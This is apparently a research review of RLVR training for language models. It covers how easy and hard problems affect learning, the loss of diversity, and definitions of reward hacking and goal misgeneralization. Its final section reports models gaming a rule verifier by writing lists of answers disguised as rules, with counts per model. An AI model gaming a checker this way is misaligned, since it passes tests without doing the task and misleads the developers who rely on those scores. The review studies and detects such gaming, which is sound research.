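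Their own method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a human solution (a prefix) to a hard problem and asks it to continue. For each problem, they try several prefixes and choose the shortest one that lets the original model succeed at least once. They then train on equal numbers of hard problems with and without prefixes. They reward the model only for its own continuation and never train it to imitate the human text. The table gives the results in per cent. No test used prefixes.

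| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard with prefixes + 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
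| Hard with prefixes + 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Without prefixes, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. Pass@16 fell much less and was slightly higher than with 256 easy problems. The model could still solve many of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, but far less reliably. The hard set consists of training problems, so these scores measure how well the model learned them, not how well it handles new ones. Easy problems substantially raised pass@1 on the two competitions, which the model had not trained on.

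Some of the drop on the hard set could be due to dilution, since adding easy problems leaves less training on hard ones. If each run has the same number of updates and samples all problems equally often, hard problems make up half of the training with 256 easy problems and about a fifth with 1,000. But dilution should slow learning from the start, and the mixed run began faster and then levelled off. The runs with prefixes also did well on the hard set despite similar dilution, although the prefixed problems provided extra practice.

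In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem, either alone or together with one easy problem. With the hard problem alone, the model earned no reward until it happened to solve it, and then learned quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated topic made it learn the hard one much more slowly. An easy problem on a closely related topic did less harm and may have helped. The paper's text reports that it sped up learning slightly, but a figure caption reports that it slowed learning.

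The two easy problems had similar success rates before training, so their different effects cannot come from how easy they were. This favours interference over a general habit of answering easy problems briefly. But there was only one example of each kind, so the result illustrates the idea more than it proves it. Qu and colleagues also infer interference from the learning curves rather than from measurements of how the gradients of different problems align.

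The researchers tried three standard ways to make the model explore: a bonus for more random token choices, a looser cap on updates, and a reward for pass@k instead of pass@1. None made noticeably more hard problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random. Imitating the full human solutions did even worse, leaving pass@1 on the hard set at 2.0%.

Prefixes seem to work because the model often goes back over the steps they contain, so it practises reasoning it could also have reached from the beginning. When the researchers told it to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the prefix, it did better on problems with prefixes and worse on the same problems without them.

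### Blocked learning without shorter answers

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues show that answers became shorter. In the mixed runs of Qu and colleagues, the randomness of token choices stayed stable or fell slightly. This gives no sign of a sudden collapse into one kind of answer, but it doesn't measure answer length. Their results are good evidence that training on problems a model already solves can hold back progress on harder ones, but not that the model had learned a shortcut.

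The mechanisms differ in what else should be true when a model fails to learn hard problems:

| Mechanism | Does it require easier problems in training? | Should answers to hard problems get shorter? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for short answers | Yes | Yes |
| No reward on hard problems | No | Not necessarily |
| Interference | Yes, or other problems that earn reward | Not necessarily |

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, by contrast, training on easy problems shifted the models towards direct answers, but they still made stable gains. Training a model on a single hard problem mainly reinforced wordy connecting phrases, so longer text after training on hard problems does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

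The mechanisms can also contribute to one another. LLaMA 3B learned to solve every two-step Blocksworld puzzle when training mixed the four levels, so the long stage of one-step puzzles probably caused the lack of reward in its sequential run. That stage could have taught the model to prefer one-step plans or interfered in some other way.

### Problems gained and problems lost

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new about hard problems even when pass@k falls, because the total combines gains and losses.

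They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and tracked its results on 976 test problems. The original model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of these. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the original model could, for a net loss of 114 problems, or about 12% of the test set.

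Many of the gains could be luck. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one correct answer in 256 attempts, and only three had five or more. If a problem's success rate stays the same and exactly one attempt across the two tests succeeds, that success is equally likely to come in either test. Yuan and colleagues point out that 68 problems counted as newly solved at two or more consecutive checks, but this is weaker evidence of real gains than it seems. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of failing all 256 initial attempts, and then a 72% chance of appearing solved at each later check. The evidence for the losses is somewhat stronger, since the original model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

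They attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on it cannot raise pass@256, but can still narrow the model's range of answers. Problems that the model solved seven or eight times out of eight made up 16% of the training weight at the start of the run and 64% by the end. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

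An experiment supports this account. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. Their algorithm gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so problems with no successes could still change the model. The model could probably solve many of these problems occasionally, because a model with a low success rate often fails eight times in a row.

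They turned this into a method that gives most of the training weight to problems with few or no successes and ignores those solved at least half the time. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the original model and 46.7% after GRPO. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so these gaps are three and five problems. The method's pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks.

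*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports that training on hard problems raised pass@k, while training on easy ones lowered it. Progress on the hard problems came late and took many more updates, and long training on them made the model gradually forget easier ones.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses fall mainly on "boundary problems", which the original model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Repeated sampling can find a correct answer to these problems, but most groups of eight sampled answers contain none. When a group has no correct answer, the problem provides no signal to preserve its rare correct answers, while updates from other problems keep changing the parameters those answers depend on. This explanation does not involve answer length.

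Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO. In a test on 3,000 problems, pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points on average, and the model lost 654 of them. That count is doubtful, because an appendix table lists only 201 losses across all problems.

To prevent the losses, Zhou first has the original model try each training problem eight times. Training proceeds as usual on problems it solves at least once. On the rest, the only training is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, this method's pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for GRPO. Its pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the original model. On boundary problems, the loss of 39 points became a gain of about two.

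Nguyen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They concentrate training on problems that the model usually fails, whereas Zhou trains normally on problems the model can already solve and protects the rest. Both approaches beat GRPO on pass@256, so removing easy problems is evidently not the only way to keep hard ones solvable.

One of Zhou's comparisons also suggests that easy problems may not be the main cause of the damage. A single run dropped the protected problems and trained only on problems that the original model had solved at least once in eight attempts. The loss on boundary problems was 12 points, compared with 39 for GRPO. If updates from the easier problems were the main cause, dropping the harder ones should not have reduced the loss so much. GRPO's updates on the hard problems may have done much of the harm, perhaps by reinforcing the few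 answers that happened to succeed and crowding out others.

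## When do easy problems help a model learn harder ones?

Some models learn to solve hard problems only if they also train on easier ones. Qwen 1.5B, for example, learned nothing from six-step Blocksworld puzzles alone, but solved about a quarter of them after training on puzzles of all lengths. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a small model on one artificial task. If training includes easy examples, a reward for the final answer is enough to teach the model a step-by-step method that also works on the hardest examples. Otherwise, the model learns practically nothing.

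### Following a chain to its end

In this task, the model gets an unordered list of arrows that form two separate chains of equal length, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S. It also gets a starting point, such as B, and has to name the last point of that chain, D. It writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the last point of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that point is the correct one and 0 otherwise, so guessing between the two ends succeeds half the time.

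An example is simple if it starts near the end of its chain. The model needs one correct step from C and three from A. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve chains of every length if it must answer at once or after a fixed number of steps. A single layer is enough if the model can follow the arrows one by one. The model could also earn almost full reward by moving back and forth along the right chain, since the reward depends only on the last point.

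At the start of training, the model has a slight preference for following an arrow forwards, but it often jumps to some other point. After a long jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. A simplified version shows why this makes distant starting points useless for learning. Suppose each step goes forward with probability f and otherwise jumps. From m steps away, the model then succeeds with probability

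½ + ½f^m.

If f rises from 0.6 to 0.7, success from one step away rises from 80% to 85%. Success from ten steps away rises only from 50.3% to 51.4%, and success from fifty steps away rises by about a millionth of a percentage point. Almost all the signal for improving f therefore comes from simple examples.

What the model learns from easy problems carries over to harder ones because the model uses the same rule at every point. Learning to step forward near the end therefore means learning to step forward everywhere.

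Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about this for a one-layer model with simplified attention, trained by following the exact gradient. If a share c of the examples starts within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to make every step go forward with probability at least 1 − ε in a time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²), where n is the length of the chains. If every example requires crossing at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The first theorem also requires that no training examples have intermediate difficulty, but the researchers think this is an artefact of their proof, because models also learned in experiments that included such examples.

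In one of those experiments, run without most of the simplifications, one-layer models trained on chains of 12 points, always starting at most four steps from the end. They then solved every test example, including those that needed eleven steps.

A model is unlikely to learn a preference for short answers on this task. The correct answer to a one-step example is short, but it uses the same step that a long example repeats many times. The model could jump straight to one of the two ends, but it would be right only half the time, whereas following the arrow always works.

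### The same effect in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations for 15 variables, all equal to 0 or 1. Most variables depended on one or two others, and the model had to find the value of one of them. The researchers measured difficulty by depth, the number of steps in the longest chain from a known value to the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent on problems of depth 14:

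| Depth of training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Models trained only on problems of depth 9 or less solved nearly all of the hardest problems, while models trained only on the hardest problems did no better, or barely better, than guessing.

Training on the hard problems failed even though the model often earned rewards. A guess is right half the time, so a group of eight guesses almost always contains both right and wrong answers, and fewer than 1% of such groups have advantages of zero. But if all eight answers are guesses, the rewarded ones are no better reasoned than the others, so the updates push the model in random directions.

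Variety alone does not explain the benefit. In another comparison, the researchers trained Qwen on three levels of difficulty, always including the hardest. It solved 96.8% of the hardest problems when the other two levels were much easier, compared with 52.9% when they were just below the hardest.

The researchers note that training only on very simple problems also failed to prepare the models for the hardest ones, though they give no figures. They repeated the experiment with a small model from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). This model had already learned from worked solutions with up to ten arithmetic operations. On problems with 20 operations, its pass@128 was 43% after training only on problems of that length and 85% after training on a mix of problems with 10 to 20 operations. The easiest problems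 in that mix were at the limit of what the model had seen before, so "simple" problems can still be fairly demanding.

Ran-Milo and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to problems in which the relevant variables formed a single chain. In 98 of them, the model had traced the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculated forwards. Training on a mix that included one-step problems had evidently not taught it to skip the working, though the researchers do not report whether its answers became shorter.

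### When only long answers are reliable

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an outcome reward makes answers longer. The task, called parity, is to multiply a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. A short answer gives only the final product, while a long one gives the running product after each number. For the input −1, +1, −1, −1, the short answer is −1 and the long one is −1, −1, +1, −1.

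The researchers first trained a small transformer to predict text that contained long and short answers, with a share p of long ones. It soon learned to get long answers right nearly every time, because each step only multiplies the previous result by one more number. With 50 inputs, it never learned to find the product in a single step, so its short answers were guesses and were right half the time. It wrote long answers about as often as they appeared in the text.

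The effect of reinforcement learning is easiest to see in STaR, a method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. A share p of all samples is long and correct, and a share (1 − p)/2 is short and correct. Among the answers that the method keeps, the share of long ones is

p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 + p).

Long answers succeed twice as often as short ones, so each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones. If 25% of the model's answers are long at the start, 40% are long after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three.

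Accuracy can jump suddenly if the model always picks its most likely next token. Every long answer begins with the first input number, and so do half of the short answers, by chance. After writing that number, the model again assigns probability 2p/(1 + p) to continuing, which is more than one half only if p is above one third. When p crosses that threshold, accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% because the model writes out the whole calculation instead of stopping after one token. This takes one round if p starts at 25% and four rounds if it starts at 5%.

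Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simple linear model, with a reward that also checks the intermediate steps. Their transformer experiments, which rewarded only the final answer, gave similar results. With 50 inputs and 25% long answers, GRPO quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100%, while the typical answer grew from one token to 50. If reinforcement learning began too early, however, answers could grow longer without becoming accurate, presumably because the model had not yet learned to carry out the calculation reliably.

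In another experiment, Llama 3.2 3B mostly gave short answers after it was fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions, 95% of which had their working removed. GRPO soon raised the model's accuracy to that of the best model fine-tuned on complete solutions, and its answers grew longer. Training on grade-school problems therefore doesn't always shorten answers, although these problems were not easy for a model that skipped the working.

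The assumption that separates this case from the feared drift is how reliable short answers are. In general, each round of STaR multiplies the odds of a long answer by

(success rate of long answers) / (success rate of short answers).

This ratio is 2 for parity. It is about 0.89 for the easy problems in the earlier toy model, where long answers succeed 80% of the time and short ones 90%, so long answers become rarer. It would be 0.16 for the untrained Qwen 1.5B on one-step Blocksworld, where guessing would have beaten reasoning. Answers grew longer in the parity experiments because long answers worked better than short ones on every problem in the training set.

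### Why practice on single steps can be enough

Easy problems can also help by making the model more reliable at each step of a harder problem. If a problem needs M steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p^M. For a five-step problem, raising p from 30% to 80%, less than a threefold increase, raises the chance of solving it from 0.24% to about 33%, a factor of about 135.

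Getting better at single steps can make the full problem learnable with GRPO by raising the share of groups of eight answers that contain a correct one from about 2% to about 96%. A model could practise single steps until it occasionally solved the full problem, then learn from the full problem directly.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether practice on single steps is enough by itself. They used four algebraic systems, presented as coded navigation, a cipher machine, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. In the navigation system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, so "forward ad" means 3 steps forward and "back ef" means 33 steps back. The model might have to combine these two moves into "back ec", which means 30 steps back.

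The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 GRPO updates, only on single operations like this one, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The original models had failed some of these test problems in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved this often was 60%. Luck can't explain these gains, because one time in eight means at least 16 correct answers in 128 attempts.

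Success on the chains also correlated with the product of the success rates of their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the required answer format, since the models earned almost no reward even on single operations when training began. However, Llama and Gemma became worse at some operations they had performed well before, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training for the highest average reward.

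The multiplication rule assumes that a model can carry out a chain once it can do the steps. This assumption failed in Blocksworld, where LLaMA 3B solved every one-step puzzle but no two-step ones after sequential training, although the rule would predict success on both. The first move in a two-step puzzle doesn't reach the goal, so the model has to look ahead. One-step puzzles give no practice in this skill because the right move reaches the goal at once.

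### When the parts do not add up

Other studies found that training on single steps often fails to help models solve problems that combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on operations on lists and other data structures. An easy task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from 0, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A harder task requires several insertions and deletions in a row. Training on single operations made the model better at those operations but little better at sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

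The gap was widest on a task where the model had to work on separate branches and later combine their results. Every version of the model, even the one without extra training, performed the single operations almost perfectly. But when the model had practiced single operations, its accuracy on the full task still fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. More practice could hardly have made the steps more reliable, so the difficulty must have been in keeping track of earlier results and combining the right ones.

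He and colleagues attribute the failures partly to accumulated errors and partly to unfamiliar intermediate results. If the single steps in training are representative of those in a 30-step task, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong will fail the whole task at most 30% of the time. But if the task leads to situations that were rare in training, the error rate there could be much higher. Transfer from long tasks to single steps is easier because a model that completes a sequence must usually get its first step right.

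In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but rarely solved problems that required both. Wang and colleagues may have found better transfer because the operations they used were new to the models, which therefore had much to gain from practice, and because each chain repeated one kind of operation.

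A little practice at combining steps can greatly help a model learn harder problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts substantially improved the model if its earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. Without that earlier training, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the parts separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from joining ordinary problems in pairs, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems.

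Easy problems can be combined to make harder ones. In *h1* (2025), models trained only on chains of GSM8K problems improved from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, although this is a gain of fewer than two problems on a 30-problem test. The difficulty of a combination depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown generalized to games with more numbers and to expressions with new structures. But they learned expressions that split the work evenly, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), before deeply nested ones.

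### Conditions for easy problems to help

These results suggest that easy problems help most when they need the same procedure as the hard ones. This was true of the chains and equations that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, and broadly true of the operations that Wang and colleagues studied. Practice on the parts often failed when the hard problem also required planning or combining results. Researchers have only partly tested this condition. *Select and Improve* and the study by He and colleagues both compared training with and without combined tasks, but neither varied how closely easy problems of equal difficulty resembled the hard ones. Qu and colleagues did vary this and found no useful transfer from arbitrary easy problems, but they used only one related and one unrelated problem.

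Being able to guess the answer seems to matter less by itself than the original claim implies. Guesses succeeded half the time on both the chains and the equations used by Ran-Milo and colleagues, yet easy examples still taught models to reason, probably because following the procedure earned more reward than guessing from early in training. The risk that easy problems hinder reasoning should be greatest when guessing earns more reward than the model's own attempts to reason, as it would have for Qwen 1.5B on one-step Blocksworld. Even that model learned to solve longer puzzles under some training schedules. The importance of this difference in reward is an inference from comparing studies, none of which varied how often a guess succeeds while keeping the problems otherwise the same.

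Easy problems are also more useful when the model does not yet have informative successes on the hard ones. Experiments support this in particular settings. Qwen 1.5B needed easier Blocksworld puzzles, while Qwen 3B, which could already solve a few six-step puzzles, did best on those when it trained only on them. The model in Qu and colleagues' study also solved hard problems occasionally, and it ended up solving a smaller share of them when easy problems were added to its training. The equations show that a correct rollout is not enough if it is only a lucky guess. The general rule is still partly inferred, because these studies used different tasks and models, and nobody has established how many real successes a model needs.

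When a model never solves a problem, an easier version of that problem may be a better starting point than an unrelated easy one. *Cog-DRIFT* describes training on reformulated versions of hard problems, with the difficulty rising as the model improved. It reports that as many as 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

The gap in difficulty between easy and hard problems also matters. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that could already perform single steps and had to learn to apply them in the right order. They trained it on a mixture of problem lengths without any schedule. When each length was only a few times the previous one, the model began to succeed at each new length soon after mastering the one before. When the gaps were much larger,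 it made almost no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly.

Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models progressed steadily when the gaps between lengths were small, but when the gaps were large, accuracy on the longer numbers stayed flat for a long time and sometimes never rose. Their proof assumes that applying the steps in the wrong order almost never gives the right answer. It therefore explains how easy problems can lead to harder ones when there are no shortcuts, but not what happens when shortcuts earn reward.

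## Is this reward hacking?

Parashar and colleagues call it reward hacking when a model exploits shortcuts on easy tasks and then fails to learn harder ones. They cite *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) for the term, but by that paper's definition their smallest Blocksworld model was not reward hacking, because it was no worse at hard puzzles after training than before. Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization are two other names for behaviour that works in training and fails elsewhere, and neither implies that the reward is faulty. The name matters mainly because it suggests what developers should change.

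### Two formal definitions

Both formal definitions compare two rewards. The proxy reward is the score used in training, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true reward measures what the designers want, but they usually cannot compute it. J(π) is the average reward a policy π earns.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as poor performance on the true reward that results from optimizing an imperfect proxy. What they define exactly is whether a pair of rewards makes this possible. Two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

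J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot whose owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no two of its eight possible choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders.

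The earlier toy model of short and long answers gives another hackable pair. When 90% of the training problems are easy, a model that always answers briefly earns more reward than one that always answers at length. If the designers care equally about easy and hard problems, they would score the brief model at 46% and the long-answering model at 55%, which reverses the ranking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable. But training may never find the policies that exploit it, and the researchers stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

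Laidlaw and his co-authors wanted to define reward hacking as an event. Their definition had to exclude proxies that were never related to the designers' aims and specify how bad the outcome must be. They do both by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy, called the base policy. For a language model, this would usually be the model before reinforcement learning.

Their first condition is that the proxy R̃ and the true reward R are positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

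r = E[(R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) × (R − J(π_base, R))] / (σ_R̃ × σ_R) > 0,

where the two σ are the standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. The second condition is that a policy π optimized for the proxy ends up with

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

True performance therefore has to fall below that of the reference policy. A model that improves less than its designers hoped does not qualify.

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, since higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The policy trained on it blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which penalizes commuting time, became about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving.

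### When the reward is right

Shortcut learning can occur even when the reward has no flaw. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules a network might learn by how widely they work. Some rules work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on new data of the same kind, but fail on data of a different kind. Other rules work in all three cases.

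"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training label was correct, but stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners, so the network learned to go by location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

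Goal misgeneralization is a narrower idea that applies only to systems that remain competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment but still acts capably and appears to optimize a different reward. To count as capable, its behaviour must be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary policy.

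Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the model must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well.

One of their examples resembles training on easy problems. An agent collects apples for reward and loses reward if a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to value shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

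A second example shows a habit that makes answers too long. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it often asked what 6 was before answering. The examples were only in the prompt, so no reward was involved.

Some writers do not separate reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. It also argues that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess, so a learned habit of guessing could count as reward hacking in the survey's sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes a badly specified goal from a wrongly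 generalized one, but notes that both can occur together.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, also treat reward hacking and shortcut learning as one phenomenon, and offer a proof that outcome rewards favour shortcuts. They assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than real reasoning, and that it predicts the reward so well in training that reasoning adds nothing. The second assumption could be true of a training set of only one-step puzzles, where one well-chosen move is always enough. It is false once the set includes longer puzzles, so the proof does not cover the mixed training sets in most of the experiments on easy problems.

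### Four test cases

A lucky guess on a one-step puzzle earns undeserved reward, but it cannot be reward hacking under either formal definition, because both compare the average rewards of whole policies. A learned policy of guessing can be reward hacking, however. Suppose a model reasons in half of its attempts and is right in 4% of those, and guesses in the other half and is right in 25% of those. It earns the proxy reward 14.5% of the time. If the designers value only correct answers that come from reasoning, it earns the true reward 2% of the time, and the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.35. If training then makes the model guess every time, the proxy reward rises to 25% and the true reward falls to zero, so this example meets both conditions in *Correlated Proxies*.

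If the designers simply want correct plans, the true reward rises from 14.5% to 25%, and the same training counts as an improvement. Blind guessing is also not a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because a rule that fails three times in four does not do well even on one-step puzzles. Always giving a single well-chosen move is a much better example of a shortcut, since it would solve every new one-step puzzle but no puzzle that needs more steps.

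A short, correct answer to an easy problem is not reward hacking. If a model solves a block puzzle by making the one move it needs and then stopping, it earns the reward by doing what the designers wanted. A problem arises only if the model is equally brief when a puzzle needs six moves. Even then, rewarding the one-move answer was correct, and the fault is in how the model carried the habit over to harder puzzles.

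Now suppose a developer rewards brevity, so that a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. If short answers to a hard problem are correct 20% of the time and long ones 30%, short answers earn 0.20 on average and long ones 0.15. Training will favour the short ones, and accuracy will fall from 30% towards 20%.

The model has found no loophole here, and a developer who wanted to trade accuracy for speed got the intended result. If the developer did not want that trade, the outcome meets the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, with accuracy as the true reward and a model that always answers at length as the reference. The proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on that model's answers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts such cases under flawed rewards, which an agent can maximize by following the scoring rules. Its other category of reward hacking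 is loosely constrained environments, in which an agent finds a bug or omission that lets it bypass the task.

The fourth case, an answer that passes a checker without solving the task, is the standard example of reward hacking. The checker accepts an answer that the designers would reject, and this may be as likely on hard tasks as on easy ones.

### Trained models against the reference policy

The Blocksworld results do not meet the test for reward hacking that Parashar and colleagues cite. Qwen 1.5B scored zero on six-step puzzles before training, so its performance on them could not fall, and it improved on the shorter puzzles.

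Reward hacking should earn a model more reward than doing the task as intended, but the cosine-trained model earned less. If the four training levels count equally, its accuracy averaged about 54%, compared with 77% after balanced training. It seems to have failed to learn part of its task. Whether that failure was goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues define it, depends on whether a little tuning would have brought out the ability to solve longer puzzles, which Parashar and colleagues did not test.

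The image model that Xia and colleagues trained on ChartQA fell slightly below its starting accuracy on two benchmarks of mathematical questions. If accuracy on those benchmarks is the true reward, the drop meets the threshold for reward hacking. But the case fits the definition only loosely, because Laidlaw and his co-authors measure both rewards on the same behaviour, whereas here the proxy scored answers about charts and the benchmarks contained other questions. The checker could have graded every chart answer correctly. Shortcut learning describes this case better, if the small drop was real at all. The audio model of Yu and colleagues does not qualify as reward hacking, because it became more accurate than the original even as its written reasoning disappeared.

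Metis-1.6 Logos is the strongest candidate for reward hacking among these models because it lost nearly half its accuracy on AIME during a training stage that, according to its developer, rewarded brevity. Most of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks, so the drop may reflect both a reward for the wrong thing and a habit that spread from those tasks to math.

### A checker that accepts lists

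*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a much clearer case of reward hacking. In its tasks, a model has to find a general rule from examples. The model reads descriptions of trains and their cars, along with which direction each train goes, and has to write a logical rule that explains why some go east and others west. A simple rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

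An ordinary checker tests whether the rule gives the right directions for the trains in the task. Instead of writing a rule, a model can pass this check by listing the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. The list gives the right directions but doesn't explain them. Some models wrote the list openly, while others put it in the form of a rule, for example that a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or one of several other named cars.

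To catch such lists, the researchers check each answer again on a logically equivalent version of the task. They rename every train and car but leave properties such as colour and length unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything. If an answer passes the first check but fails the second, Helff and colleagues call it a reward shortcut. Unlike a shortcut that works only on easy problems, such a list passes the ordinary checker at any difficulty.

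The benchmark has four tiers of 250 tasks each. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a model solved with a real rule and, in brackets, the number of tasks where only the ordinary checker accepted its answer.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 77 (3) | 50 (1) |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 100 (0) | 100 (1) | 74 (23) | 44 (59) |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 100 (0) | 85 (0) | 26 (0) | 8 (0) |
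| GPT-5 nano | 99 (0) | 74 (37) | 12 (147) | 3 (184) |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 81 (2) | 60 (1) | 11 (3) | 2 (7) |
| Olmo-3 32B | 99 (0) | 68 (0) | 11 (0) | 2 (0) |
| GPT-4o | 95 (0) | 31 (0) | 2 (0) | 1 (0) |

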